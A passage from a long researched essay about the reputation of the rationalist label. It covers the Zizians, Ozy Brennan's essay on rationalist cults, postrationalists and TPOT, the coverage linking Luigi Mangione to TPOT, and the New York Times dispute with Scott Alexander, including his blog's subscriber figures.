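The participants also disagreed about how much rationalists had contributed to EA's beginnings. The sceptic claimed that they had played no part in its early days. Others cited William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, who has described the movement as a confluence of GiveWell, LessWrong and Giving What We Can. The sceptic had joined EA in Sydney in about 2014, where the EA group held joint events with the local LessWrong, transhumanist and Science Party groups to increase attendance. Wise notes that the EA and rationalist scenes hardly overlap in some cities but overlap a lot in others, above all in the Bay Area. An EA group in Sydney would have lost almost nothing by separating from rationalists, whereas one in Berkeley would have lost friends, housemates and a conference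 venue.

Some rationalist culture was unfamiliar even on this forum. One reader had to search the web for a meme that the post gave as typical of rationalists, and was dismayed to find that it was sexual. Everyone who joined the discussion knew the word "rationalist", as one would expect in the movement closest to the rationalists.

Complaints about reputation went both ways. One commenter asked whether rationalists should stay associated with EA, which the commenter thought had done harm by supporting companies that build ever larger AI systems and by supporting Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor convicted of fraud in 2023. Another participant asked what rationalists had to do with Bankman-Fried. A third recalled that much of the early investment in his trading firm came from Jaan Tallinn, a major rationalist donor, but added that Bankman-Fried did not rely on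 the rationalist name once he was successful. For effective altruists worried about reputation in 2024, Bankman-Fried was therefore a more direct problem than the rationalists were.

Most of the reasons people gave for distancing themselves had little to do with how the word "rationalist" sounds to outsiders. Someone who thinks rationalists tolerate racism would want to leave even without any press coverage. Bad press was the only reason in the thread that concerned reputation itself, and the participants gave no example of an EA organisation that had lost money or access because of its ties to rationalists. Wise collected complaints from both sides. Some people think rationalists waste their "weirdness points", and some think effective altruists care too much about image. She has also heard that effective altruists took key ideas from odd corners of the internet while disdaining the people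 there, which is a fair description of how label avoidance looks to the people left behind. She guesses that organisations in the two movements do best with some independence from each other.

### The Zizians

"Zizians" is an outsiders' name for a loose set of people around the blogger Jack "Ziz" LaSota. They don't use the name or consider themselves a group. Several had spent time among the Bay Area's rationalists before falling out with them. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and others at a protest against a CFAR retreat in California. By the time most people heard of the Zizians, in early 2025, they had been hostile to the rationalist community for more than five years.

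Authorities have linked the Zizians to six deaths. One member, Emma Borhanian, died in 2022 during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. At the end of that year, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025, and days later a shootout in Vermont killed David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a Zizian.

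Seven members were in jail awaiting trial in early February 2026, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). Prosecutors in California have charged two of them over the 2022 attack and a third, Maximilian Snyder, with killing Lind. Nobody faces charges for the deaths of Zajko's parents, and Zajko denies any role. Prosecutors in Vermont accuse Teresa Youngblut of murdering Maland and are seeking the death penalty. She pleaded not guilty, according to WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025).

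LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank face gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, and Blank left jail on bail later in February, according to the Associated Press' *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out* (2026). LaSota also faces a federal gun charge. That case was still open in November 2026, when Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported that she would represent herself.

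Writers differed in how they described the Zizians. Max Read, whose newsletter had about 50,000 subscribers, called them a "transcontinental Rationalist cult" and set out to explain why rationalism had been a breeding ground for such groups. A long news agency report carried by WHYY described them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. It never used the word "rationalist", so somebody who learned of the killings from it would have no reason to think of LessWrong.

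One agency's court reporting suggests that the word came up mainly where writers were explaining a subculture to curious readers. Reporters covering the trials had little reason to use a term they would have had to define. This is a narrow sample, however, and long magazine features did discuss the group's rationalist past.

The name "Zizian" caused the harm. Before the arrests in Maryland, a state trooper told a local man to search for it online. The trooper later testified that news coverage of the six deaths had heightened his suspicions. Blank's lawyer argued that the court should not detain her client "because of the company in which he was arrested". Most rationalists had little to fear from that name, but they had to decide what to say when a writer such as Read called the Zizians rationalists.

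### A rationalist on rationalist cults

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay by Ozy Brennan that Asterisk published in August 2025, does not give the easy answer that the Zizians had left and so were no longer rationalists. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with the Zizians and other troubled groups, as well as people who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and the father of their child's best friend. These ties are a reason for caution, but they also led people to talk who would have refused an outside journalist.

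Brennan concedes that the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which came to believe that they were dealing with demons. Brennan puts part of the blame on the Sequences. In Brennan's reading, these essays implicitly promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can become brilliant, successful and one of the few who shape humanity's future. Brennan says this is untrue. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, including mental illness, trauma and unemployment, who are also the least able to leave when a group turns bad.

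Brennan's largest concession is that ideas themselves can cause harm. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs did the damage, whereas scholars of abusive groups often treat beliefs as an excuse and blame threats, sleep deprivation or a manipulative leader. The Zizians had spent years arguing for an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, under which one should always escalate when threatened. Brennan attributes the violence directly to this belief, and points out that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. This argument assumes that Snyder and the others did what prosecutors allege, which no court had established. Brennan also admits that any account of the Zizians' inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask.

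Rationalists do not generally believe in escalating when threatened, but they admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything that follows from a belief, and "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even when that requires breaking rules. This combination led rationalists to take COVID-19 and AI seriously before most people did, but Brennan thinks it is dangerous because it lets someone with a bad theory do much more harm than someone who holds the same theory without acting on it. People who distrust experts may also end up trusting someone worse. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists do outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities".

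In this account, AI safety is a source of pressure. Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it, but many people lack the skills to work on AI policy or technical safety research. Some attach themselves to any project that looks as if it might help. They may face repeated rejection or move from one small grant to the next, and the less lucky end up in a group like those the essay describes. Brennan asks the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in the field, and to stop treating people as uncool if they never get one.

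Brennan denies that the community as a whole is a cult and describes it as remarkably functional. Brennan says Yudkowsky shows little interest in leading a cult, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and has stayed out of efforts to organise the community. Groups with a task in the outside world mostly turned out well. At Benton House, the first rationalist group house, one member learned to drive and got his first programming job. The groups that went wrong spent their days in very long conversations about psychology and each other. One interviewee remembered tense ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades.

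Brennan leaves open whether rationalists have more such groups than other people do. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since abuse and even murder are common enough elsewhere but seldom come with a philosophical justification. The essay has no figures that could settle this, and nobody seems to have counted such groups in start-ups, churches or yoga schools. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether half a dozen groups is unusual for a community of several thousand people, though it sounds like a lot.

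The essay probably harms the label less than its title suggests. Critics can now quote a rationalist who admits that the community's founding texts supply the raw material for a cult, but they could already point to the Zizians. If the community had answered only that the Zizians "weren't really rationalists," it would have looked evasive to anyone who knew the history.

Brennan advises rationalists to stay friends with people in a group that is going bad, and not to make them defend it. The advice draws on the example of Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology and ended in factions fighting each other with occult rituals. As Leverage fell out of favour, its members found that they had to justify or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with people who might have told them that something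 was wrong. Brennan's advice may well be right for the people inside such a group, but it also makes it harder to protect the rationalist name by shutting people out. When a member does something terrible, reporters will find recent friendships with rationalists, whereas in the Zizians' case they found a feud that had lasted for years.

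## Postrationalists and "this part of Twitter"

Most people who drift away from the rationalists, like Wise, do so quietly, but the postrationalists gave their departure a name. They had taken rationalist ideas seriously, decided that something important was missing, and looked for it in things that many LessWrong readers distrust, such as meditation, religion and theatre. Many of them later found each other on Twitter (now X), in a loose network of accounts known as TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter". They are a good test of whether a new label helps, because they kept many of the same friends and interests.

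### What the postrationalists found missing

Gordon Worley belonged to an early postrationalist circle in Berkeley and described its history in an undated talk, *A Short History of Postrationality*. In about 2014, he and two friends got talking about the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan at a house party, and they started a book club that met every two or three weeks. It bothered them that many of their friends had taken the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops and yet "still kind of sucked", by which Worley meant that these friends weren't reaching their own goals.

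Worley thinks rationalists generalised from easy cases, the problems that any clever person could solve by thinking hard because nobody had bothered before. This approach didn't work for his own anxiety and depression, which thinking arguably made worse. It helped him to go out and have experiences that showed him another way to live. He calls the missing element "integration", meaning that people have to live by what they know instead of only having a theory about it.

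Club members looked for this in the books on their reading list. Worley describes *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports manual, as secretly a book about Zen. They learned from Keith Johnstone's *Impro*, a book on improvised theatre, about masks and trance, in which an actor puts on a mask and lets the character take over. Rationalists also read *Impro*, but Asterisk's essay on their blogs mentions it as a reference work for people who wanted to be more charming.

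In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tara Isabella Burton, a novelist who writes about religion, reported similar complaints among effective altruists. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. He had chosen friends partly for their usefulness in preventing human extinction, and had written off some kinds of creativity as useless. He changed his mind only after depression and a stress-related illness left him unable to work. He also came to think that rationalists, who aim to find the truth, were neglecting one way of doing so by dismissing intuition as "woo", a mocking word for mysticism.

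### Meta-rationality and Ribbonfarm

The scene's most developed idea came from David Chapman, a Buddhist with a background in AI research, who writes the website *Meaningness*. Chapman argues that a formal method works only once someone has decided what the problem is, which terms to use and what counts as evidence. He calls the skill of making those decisions meta-rationality. It involves choosing between systems of reasoning, or adapting them, when none quite fits the situation.

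In one of his examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the fridge and is told, "Yes, in the cells of the eggplant." This is true, and learning more about the fridge wouldn't reveal what is wrong with the answer. The person answering has to notice that the asker is thirsty and choose a meaning of "water" to suit. If the asker were worried about damp, the eggplant might be worth mentioning. Bayes' theorem doesn't help with this choice, because a person can use it only after deciding which claim to assign a probability to.

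Rationalists can fairly reply that they knew this already. The Sequences include a long series of essays on words, in which Yudkowsky advises people arguing over a term to stop using it and describe what they want to know.

Postrationalists have used Kegan's theory of adult development to describe how they differ from rationalists. In this theory, some adults live by the expectations of people around them, others live by a system of principles they have made their own, and a few can step back from any one system and use several. Postrationalists tend to place rationalists at the second of these stages and themselves at the third. Worley thinks nobody can skip the rationalist stage. The scheme is flattering to those who use it and hard to argue against, because they can tell any critic that he hasn't reached their stage yet.

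Chapman has repeatedly said that his work is not a response to LessWrong, though the site's users often treat him as their critic. He has also said that he doesn't really understand the site's version of rationality, although he has occasionally criticised it. A LessWrong commenter linked to six such statements to correct another user who had counted Chapman among the writers reacting against the site. The prefix "post" therefore suits Worley, who came out of the rationalist community, better than Chapman, who reached similar ideas by another route. Worley regards postrationality and meta-rationality as basically the same thing, with two names for historical reasons.

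Ribbonfarm, a blog by Venkatesh Rao to which Sarah Perry contributed, also arrived at similar ideas, from another starting point. Its writers often drew on the idea of "legibility", from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. New York's numbered grid is legible because an official with a map can understand it at once, unlike Boston's winding streets, though residents can find their way around them. Scott warns that planners often destroy working arrangements because they cannot see why they work. Postrationalists extend this warning to customs and beliefs, and want to know what a ritual does for people before discarding it as irrational.

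Burton quotes Perry as saying that no single ritual order will last forever, but that rituals may contain "micronutrients or vitamins" that people could discover and learn to supply in modern conditions. Chapman takes a similar middle position on meaning, which he considers "real but not definite". On this view, people neither find the meaning of their lives ready-made nor simply invent it.

Both rationalists and postrationalists are interested in ritual. In 2018 Burton went to a Secular Solstice in New York, a ceremony run by rationalists, where participants put out candles to represent the end of superstition. A rationalist gathering she attended that year included a talk on Tarot. One reader of both groups thought that rationalists write about ritual to build a rationalist community, whereas postrationalists see it as a general human need and practise it in communities they already belong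 to. Chapman, for instance, takes part in Buddhist rituals.

### A horoscope that helps

Suppose a woman reads her horoscope every morning. One day she reads that she should mend a neglected friendship, so she calls an old friend and they make up. She concludes that the horoscope is good for her.

A rationalist would separate the claim that the planets have something to do with her day from the claim that her morning routine helps. She could test the first by asking somebody to give her the horoscope for her own sign on some mornings and for a random other sign on the rest, without telling her which. If the wrong horoscopes help her just as much, the planets contribute nothing, though the routine could still help. The rationalist would probably advise her to keep the routine and drop the astrology, perhaps by drawing a card with a question on it instead, since she might otherwise turn down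 a good job one day because of the position of Mercury.

A postrationalist of Chapman's sort would expect the same result from the test but would be wary of the replacement. Horoscopes draw on old characters and stories, and they give her something to discuss with her friends. Nobody knows which of these features helps her, and the card might not help her at all. The postrationalist might tell her to keep the horoscope, use it as a prompt for reflection, and ignore it when choosing a medicine.

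A rationalist could agree with all of this and suggest that she try the card for a month to find out. The remaining disagreement is that rationalists usually want a reason to keep a practice that rests on a false belief, while postrationalists want a reason to give up one that works.

From the outside, a postrationalist who keeps the horoscope looks just like a neighbour who believes in astrology. This is why Worley regretted the word "postrationality" almost as soon as he had introduced it to his circle. It let people who had never learned to reason carefully claim that they had moved beyond it. He thinks something similar happened to postmodernism.

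Religious believers have a different complaint. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic convert and former employee of the Center for Applied Rationality, told Burton that postrationalists try out religion "like it's recreational drugs". Burton largely agrees that they care more about what spirituality does for a person than about whether its claims are true. She thinks they share this with rationalists, since both groups have great faith in people's power to remake themselves.

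### From blogs to Twitter and Vibecamp

Worley's circle fell apart as its members moved on with their lives, and the conversation continued on Twitter among readers of Ribbonfarm. The scene probably had several beginnings. Worley recalls getting the circle to call itself postrationalist, but a reader of his history pointed out that a map Alexander drew in 2014 already included Chapman and the Ribbonfarm writers, and that another blogger had published a table of contents for postrationality that year. Worley replied that he had forgotten some of this.

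Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, traces the use of "postrat" for a group of Twitter users to 2016 and dates TPOT's growth to around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. Burton attributes the growth to Twitter's algorithms, which recommended postrationalists and rationalists to each other, and to isolation, which made people more aware that they needed company. In September 2020, Alterman announced the "dawn of the metatribe", his term for a wider group that was spiritual without being New Age and scientific without expecting science to answer everything.

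Rationalists had built their reputations on long essays, but TPOT's best-known accounts tweeted a mix of sincere reflection and jokes, often under pseudonyms. When Burton wrote, an account called eigenrobot had 43,000 followers and one called Zero H. P. Lovecraft had 98,000. The second was popular with postrationalists, although its owner had rejected that label.

In 2022, a LessWrong user who was active in TPOT tried to explain to sceptical rationalists why people liked it. The user had tweeted that when followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory talk about a cabal of paedophile elites, they don't mean it literally and are really talking about the patriarchy. The tweet was a joke with a serious point, that people overlook extreme beliefs when moderates explain them away. The user estimated that a blog essay making this point would have had 750 readers, whereas 75,000 people had laughed at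 the tweet. Commenters doubted that many of those 75,000 had given it any thought.

The new label probably had little to do with the hundredfold difference in audience. Jokes reach more people than essays no matter who writes them, and this user was still posting on LessWrong.

TPOT also met offline, most famously at gatherings called Vibecamp. One of the sceptics in the 2022 discussion credited postrationalists with organising a summer camp for about 400 people, apparently the first Vibecamp. The sceptic was not very impressed, because rationalists drew similar numbers to their solstice celebrations once or twice a year. In June 2023, according to Know Your Meme, TPOT posters were arguing about how awkward some people at Vibecamp had been.

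By then the network had spread to the newsletter platform Substack and to the social network Bluesky, where it formed a visible cluster on maps of early users. Nobody seems to have published figures on its size in 2025 or 2026. Worley describes the community as "fragmented, splintered" and too big to be one thing. He partly blames a process Chapman has described, in which enthusiasts create a subculture, casual fans dilute it, and people who want to exploit it arrive last. Worley gave his talk to a small group interested in altruism and "integral theory", a spiritual account of human development. When somebody asked how many people his writing had helped become postrationalists, he said he knew of five, six or seven.

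### An exit or a new name

Several people who knew both groups saw little difference in how they reasoned. The LessWrong user with the QAnon joke thought that people on Twitter called themselves "postrats" mainly to annoy rationalists, and that the scene included unusually many regular rationalists. Another LessWrong user, who had been to a few postrationalist meetups, had met some people who reasoned exactly like rationalists, some who took no interest in how to reason, and some who believed in astrology, karma or UFOs. This user guessed that those with no interest in how to reason sometimes replaced rationalist methods with common sense, but not when that would have helped, and that the believers' methods were mostly just worse. A third, who enjoyed writers from both groups, compared the groups to hobbyists from the same pool of people, some of whom prefer model trains and some Dungeons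 & Dragons.

In an older discussion on LessWrong, one user argued that postrationalists had made up the version of rationalism they were moving on from. Yudkowsky doesn't teach that emotions are unimportant or that intuition is always wrong, and the Center for Applied Rationality teaches classes on using both. The user said that Yudkowsky was a postrationalist by the postrationalists' own definitions. According to the user, readers of the Sequences had hoped to become unusually successful, and most had not. The user suspected that postrationalists dealt with this disappointment by dropping the rationalist label, so that the failures would be associated with the label and not with them.

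Another participant, who admired the postrationalists, was unusually frank about avoiding the rationalist label. Their thinking owed a lot to LessWrong, but they didn't want their comments there to be the first thing strangers found when searching for their real name. They would not defend rationality wholeheartedly to people they didn't know well, and they were selective about linking to rationalist writing under their own name. They added that many people in start-ups read the Sequences, keep what is useful and move on, partly because of the stigma. This account is better evidence of a perceived disadvantage than most, because the person described specific precautions and had no quarrel with rationalists to justify. But it is one person's expectation, and they didn't report losing a job or a client.

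Worley argues that the break was real. He has often heard the objection that if rationality means whatever works, postrationality is just more of it. He agrees that this is true of rationality as an ideal, but says that in practice rationalists act as though a good enough model of the world could replace contact with it. He often describes the typical rationalist as "secretly a logical positivist". The logical positivists were 20th-century philosophers who hoped to build all reliable knowledge out of logic and observation. Worley says rationalists deny being positivists and then immediately act as if positivism were true.

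One reader compared the flaws in positivism to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shook the foundations of mathematics but has practically no effect on high-school maths. Worley agreed that the flaws usually make no difference, but gave AI alignment as an exception. Someone who wants to prove that an AI's goals fit with human flourishing has to define many concepts formally. People get by without such definitions because they share assumptions, which an AI may not share. This is a serious point, although plenty of rationalists have worried about the same thing.

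Worley's best evidence is his own life. He says most of his days used to be a three or four out of ten and are now a nine. He never tracked this, and he credits much of it to Buddhist practice, which he says he would not have taken up without postrationalism. In the 2022 discussion, a commenter asked whether postrationalists in general were happier than rationalists. The reply was that they didn't need to be happier, as long as they didn't claim to be smarter.

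Leaving changed how Worley and Alterman spent their time and what they hoped for. But as a method of reasoning, postrationalism is hard to distinguish from rationalism done well. Its defenders rarely describe a concrete problem that a competent rationalist would get wrong and a postrationalist would get right. Many people in TPOT also kept reading LessWrong while following some funnier accounts, and never left rationalism or changed what they called themselves.

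### Luigi Mangione and TPOT

On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan. Five days later police arrested Luigi Mangione, a 26-year-old former data engineer. Internet users searched his accounts for a motive, and some of them decided that he belonged to TPOT or was close to it. By the next day the connection was well known enough that Know Your Meme had published an explainer, *What Is 'TPOT' On Twitter?* (2024).

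The link rested on what Mangione had read, followed and shared. According to the explainer, he had interacted with TPOT accounts and reposted sayings from one called Lindy Man. Read listed some of the accounts Mangione followed, including those of the journalist Ezra Klein, OpenAI's Sam Altman, the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the podcaster Joe Rogan. Read placed him close to TPOT, but also to the "intellectual dark web", a group of commentators opposed to progressive orthodoxy, and to the "grey tribe", a term Alexander coined in 2014 for libertarian-leaning, atheist technology enthusiasts who fit in with neither Democrats nor Republicans.

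Mangione's account is weak evidence that he belonged to TPOT. Read himself thought that Mangione's views were probably near those of the median white man in his twenties with a job in technology. If so, most people with similar accounts have no connection to TPOT. The *Los Angeles Times* article "The mysterious ideology of Luigi Mangione" (2024) attributes the phrase "TPOT adjacent" to observers of internet subcultures and cites no statement by Mangione that he belonged.

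The best evidence of a connection concerns the older movements. The writer Gurwinder Bhogal, who had talked with Mangione online, told the Los Angeles Times that Mangione had urged him to arrange group video calls about rationalism, Stoicism and effective altruism, but the calls never took place. Mangione also complained that the people around him were on a "different wavelength", and Bhogal thought he wanted to join a community of like-minded people, which suggests he had not found one.

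The Spectator's *Inside the mind of Luigi Mangione*, written by a former moderator of a chat server Mangione had taken part in, describes his apparent conviction that technology and modernity had led people astray as the closest thing he had to a worldview. Few rationalists would put it that way, though some postrationalists might.

The writers who made the connection mostly warned against reading much into it. *The very online 'gray tribe' philosophy of alleged UnitedHealthcare killer Luigi Mangione* (Dodds, 2024) found little evidence that the worldview had inspired the killing and pointed out that people in this subculture are more likely to call for randomised trials than for armed revolt. Read thought a mental breakdown or back pain was more likely to be a factor than self-improvement podcasts. New Lines Magazine's *Lost in the Luigi Mangione Fun House* mentions an affinity with the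 grey tribe but concludes that neither left-wing nor right-wing ideology appeared to have driven him. Mary Beth Altier, who studies political violence at New York University, told the Los Angeles Times that such attacks increasingly come from a personal grievance about one issue.

Mangione's own account fits that explanation. In August 2026, he pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges over the killing. *Luigi Mangione enters guilty plea in NYC federal court* (Feuerherd and Max, 2026) reports that he told the judge he had planned the killing after years of pain from a broken back. The article mentions neither rationalists nor TPOT. *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (Miller, 2026) reports that a federal judge will sentence him on 18 December and that he is also trying to have a separate state murder case thrown out.

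Despite the new label, the story still involved both postrationalists and rationalists. Writers could hardly explain TPOT without explaining the rationalism it came after. Dodds treated "gray tribe" and "the rationalist movement" as two names for one subculture, and raised the idea of a "rationalist assassin". Know Your Meme called Alexander a prominent TPOT personality, although he is one of the best-known rationalists. Later, the journalist Mathew Ingram wrote about the Zizians in *How did Rationalism lead to the creation of a murder cult?* and added that Mangione was possibly a member of the grey tribe, which connected rationalists with two unrelated sets of killings.

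People in TPOT reacted with surprise, and a San Francisco news site reported that some of them were debating whether to count Mangione as one of their own. A LessWrong commenter objected that the debate revealed how they saw Mangione but not what he thought of TPOT. None of the coverage mentions a postrationalist or rationalist who lost work, money or readers over the connection.

One reason may be that so few people understood it. The Know Your Meme explainer had drawn only 7,862 views, although the crime was one of the most heavily covered of the decade. The Los Angeles Times quoted a user who joked about being removed from the family group chat for telling relatives that the gunman was a "tpot adjacent" reader of the Unabomber, not a far-left radical.

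## Astral Codex Ten and its readers

Scott Alexander's blog reaches far more people than Vibecamp or the LessWrong census, and most of its readers probably don't identify as rationalists. In February 2021 the *New York Times* published a critical article about the blog and the community around it. If a writer loses readers or money because of bad publicity for rationalists, the loss should show up in the blog's figures after that date.

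### The closing of Slate Star Codex

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, was preparing a story about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. According to Alexander (2020), Metz said the story would be mostly positive and would describe the blog as an interesting gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of others on some aspects of the coronavirus. But Metz had also discovered Alexander's real surname, which Alexander had tried to keep secret, and planned to print it. Alexander took down all 1,557 posts and left a notice explaining why.

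Scott Alexander wanted to keep his full name private in 2020 mainly because he was a psychiatrist. He thought that patients who could read his daily thoughts would have too personal a relationship with him. Blogging had also hurt his career before. *Still Alive*, the Astral Codex Ten post that announced his return, describes a job interview in the early 2010s, when he still blogged under his full name. The interviewer had found the blog and asked whether having one made him irresponsible and unprofessional. He got no training post that year, so he deleted the blog and started again under a pseudonym. He says the old blog contained nothing controversial, and that the interviewer objected to blogging itself. In 2020 he was mainly afraid that patients and employers would find his blog, not that they would learn he was a rationalist.

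The notice made him much better known. It had 513,000 readers, and 7,500 people signed a petition supporting him. So many people cancelled their subscriptions to the *Times* that its customer service agents started asking callers whether they were calling "about that blog thing". But strangers also posted his full name online and phoned his employer to try to get him fired. He left the job and lost a five-digit sum in advertising and donations.

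By September 2020, Scott Siskind had decided that he could not stay anonymous. He told Slate Star Codex readers that he was negotiating with Substack, which had promised to build him a comment section like his old one and to let him keep nearly everything free to read. In January 2021 he restarted the blog there as Astral Codex Ten and gave his real name. By then he believed that the *Times* had dropped its story about him.

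### The article and the replies

Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared on 13 February 2021. *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to it the same day and drew 324 comments. Metz described a blog with influential readers in Silicon Valley, including Paul Graham and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe. He wrote that many rationalists had embraced effective altruism, but he focused much of the article on Alexander's views on race and gender. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) took the article's central thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in one sense, since some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he considered the benefit worth the risk.

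In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander answered four of the charges. Metz had written that Alexander "aligned himself" in one post with the political scientist Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* suggested that race and IQ are connected. Alexander replied that in the post he had agreed with Murray on a different point, that poor people need a guaranteed income because many of them cannot simply retrain as programmers. Metz had also written that Alexander compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander said he had meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that he had crossed out the sentence years earlier and asked people to stop quoting it.

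The third charge was that he was a bad ally to women in technology. He answered that he had cited studies in which women lose interest in the field by high school, and had written that men and women do not differ in average ability. The fourth was that he had links to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel. He replied that he had met Thiel once, at a party, where they exchanged about two sentences, and that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden.

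The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what they implied. Metz had written "some feminists", which is compatible with Alexander's account of whom he meant, and Alexander conceded the distant connection to Thiel. The sentence about Murray is harder to defend, because readers would naturally take it to mean that Alexander agreed with Murray about race. Alexander believed the paper had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest, though he did not exactly accuse it of lying. Only a few weeks earlier, he had told his readers that theories of this kind were false and that Metz had probably not set out to attack him.

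The journalist Matthew Yglesias called Metz's *New York Times* article terrible in his newsletter, Slow Boring, though he found Alexander's view of the newspaper's motives too conspiratorial. Yglesias summarized the article's argument as saying that Silicon Valley must be a hotbed of racism and sexism because influential people there like Alexander's blog, which has expressed views on race or gender that progressives disapprove of. He called this argument specious but did not say whether its conclusion was true. He also thought Metz had missed a better story, the blog's following well outside the technology industry. The columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read the blog, and David Brooks had quoted it in the *Times*.

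Yglesias argued that anyone looking for controversial opinions should have looked at effective altruism. He quoted a calculation by Alexander about the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter. Alexander assumed that the campaign alone had stopped every serving police officer from harming another unarmed black person, saving 100 lives a year for 20 years. Divided among five million participants, those 2,000 lives come to 1/2500 of a life each. Alexander thought a donor could save as much by giving one dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation. On these figures, the bus fares people paid to reach the protests could have saved more black lives than the protests did. Yglesias called this "an extremely hot take", and Alexander did argue it, unlike his supposed agreement with Murray about race.

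Yglesias explained such passages by saying that rationalists deliberately ignore how a claim will sound to other people when they are trying to work out what is true. He thought journalists had gone too far in the other direction, but he didn't fully accept the rationalist approach either. He highly recommended the blog but said he would not endorse its worldview. He was not a neutral judge, since he had taken the same kind of deal from Substack as Alexander and had been a guest on Julia Galef's podcast.

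Other established writers criticised the article. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* lists eight of them besides Alexander, along with three who took the newspaper's side, and describes Elizabeth Spiers as the most compelling of the three. The list shows that well-known commentators could take Alexander's side in public, though one blogger's list can't show how common that view was. One of the eight, Freddie deBoer, later used Aaronson's comment section to attack the rationalists' claims about AI.

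### Subscribers and income

The terms of Alexander's deal offer an unusual way to check whether the article cost him money. Substack had told him how much it thought he could earn in a year, an undisclosed figure he calls X. When he refused to believe it, Substack offered to pay him a fixed percentage of X in advance, in return for the same percentage of his first-year subscription revenue. As an invented example, if X were $200,000 and the percentage were 80, Substack would pay him $160,000 and keep 80% of what his subscribers paid. If they paid $210,000, Substack would keep $168,000, and he would be $8,000 worse off than without the deal.

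In March 2021, a month after the article, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that his subscriber revenue was very slightly above Substack's forecast, so he had lost money by accepting the advance. Substack had made the forecast before the article came out, so a large loss of paying readers should have left him below it.

However, the forecast may have been cautious. Yglesias said he would have made $775,000 in his first year if he had not taken an advance, but would keep only $380,000 because he did. He beat Substack's expectations by a wide margin, while Alexander only just beat them. In principle the article could have held Alexander back, but two writers are too few to show what a normal margin was.

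Judging by subscriptions, the controversy seems to have helped him at first. Thousands of people bought subscriptions when the blog opened, and several hundred of these expired in January 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Subscription Drive + Free Unlocked Posts*. The blog's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* attributes the early burst of support to both the launch and the *Times* coverage. These came within a few weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Paid subscriptions rose gradually through the first year, fell every year from 2022, and were levelling out by early 2025.

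This decline began when the first annual subscriptions came up for renewal, so it is unlikely to be a delayed reaction to the article. Some of the people who left had probably joined to show support during the dispute. Alexander had also asked Substack to remove its usual requests to subscribe, so fewer people thought of paying.

Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* reports that the blog was gaining about 20,000 unpaid subscribers a year and losing a net 500 or so paid ones. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, put the yearly loss of paid subscribers at roughly 10%, which implies a total of around 5,000. At the full price of $10 a month, they would have brought in up to $50,000 a month. He called his income from the blog "embarrassingly large".

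*Meet the Meetups Czar*, by Slime Mold Time Mold, reports that by about August 2026 the blog had some 125,000 subscribers and was the third-bestselling Substack publication in the Science category. An undated copy of the Science chart on Reletter, a site that tracks newsletters, ranks it second. The only figure for the years before the move is Alexander's estimate that Slate Star Codex had "tens of thousands" of readers. Website readers and newsletter subscribers aren't directly comparable, so the exact growth is unknown, but the audience clearly did not collapse.

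Fewer people answered Scott Alexander's reader survey in 2025 than in 2019, even though his mailing list grew, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people read his blog.

Aaronson had expected much worse in 2020, when he saw the planned article as an "existential threat" to the community. His fear had faded by the time it appeared, judging by the title of his February 2021 reply. The fear was wrong about the community's most widely read blog. The figures are weaker evidence about the community as a whole, because they can't count students who read the article and decided to stay away from LessWrong. Aaronson publicly defended Alexander within a day or so of publication, but he didn't adopt the rationalist label for another four years because he feared being sneered at.

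The attention may also have changed what Alexander writes. *Why Do I Suck?*, from early 2022, responds to readers who preferred his older posts. In a reader survey six months earlier, most people had said the quality was about the same, and those who saw a decline mostly dated it to several years before the move to Substack. Alexander wrote that, as far as he could tell, the *Times* had not scared him into submission. But he admitted that if a post got a thousand fans and two haters, he tended to think about the haters, and that this gradually made his style less idiosyncratic. He also found it harder to think aloud than when his blog was small, because when a famous blogger says that some vaccine data looks odd, people treat it as an announcement.

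### Sheon Han on rationalist writing

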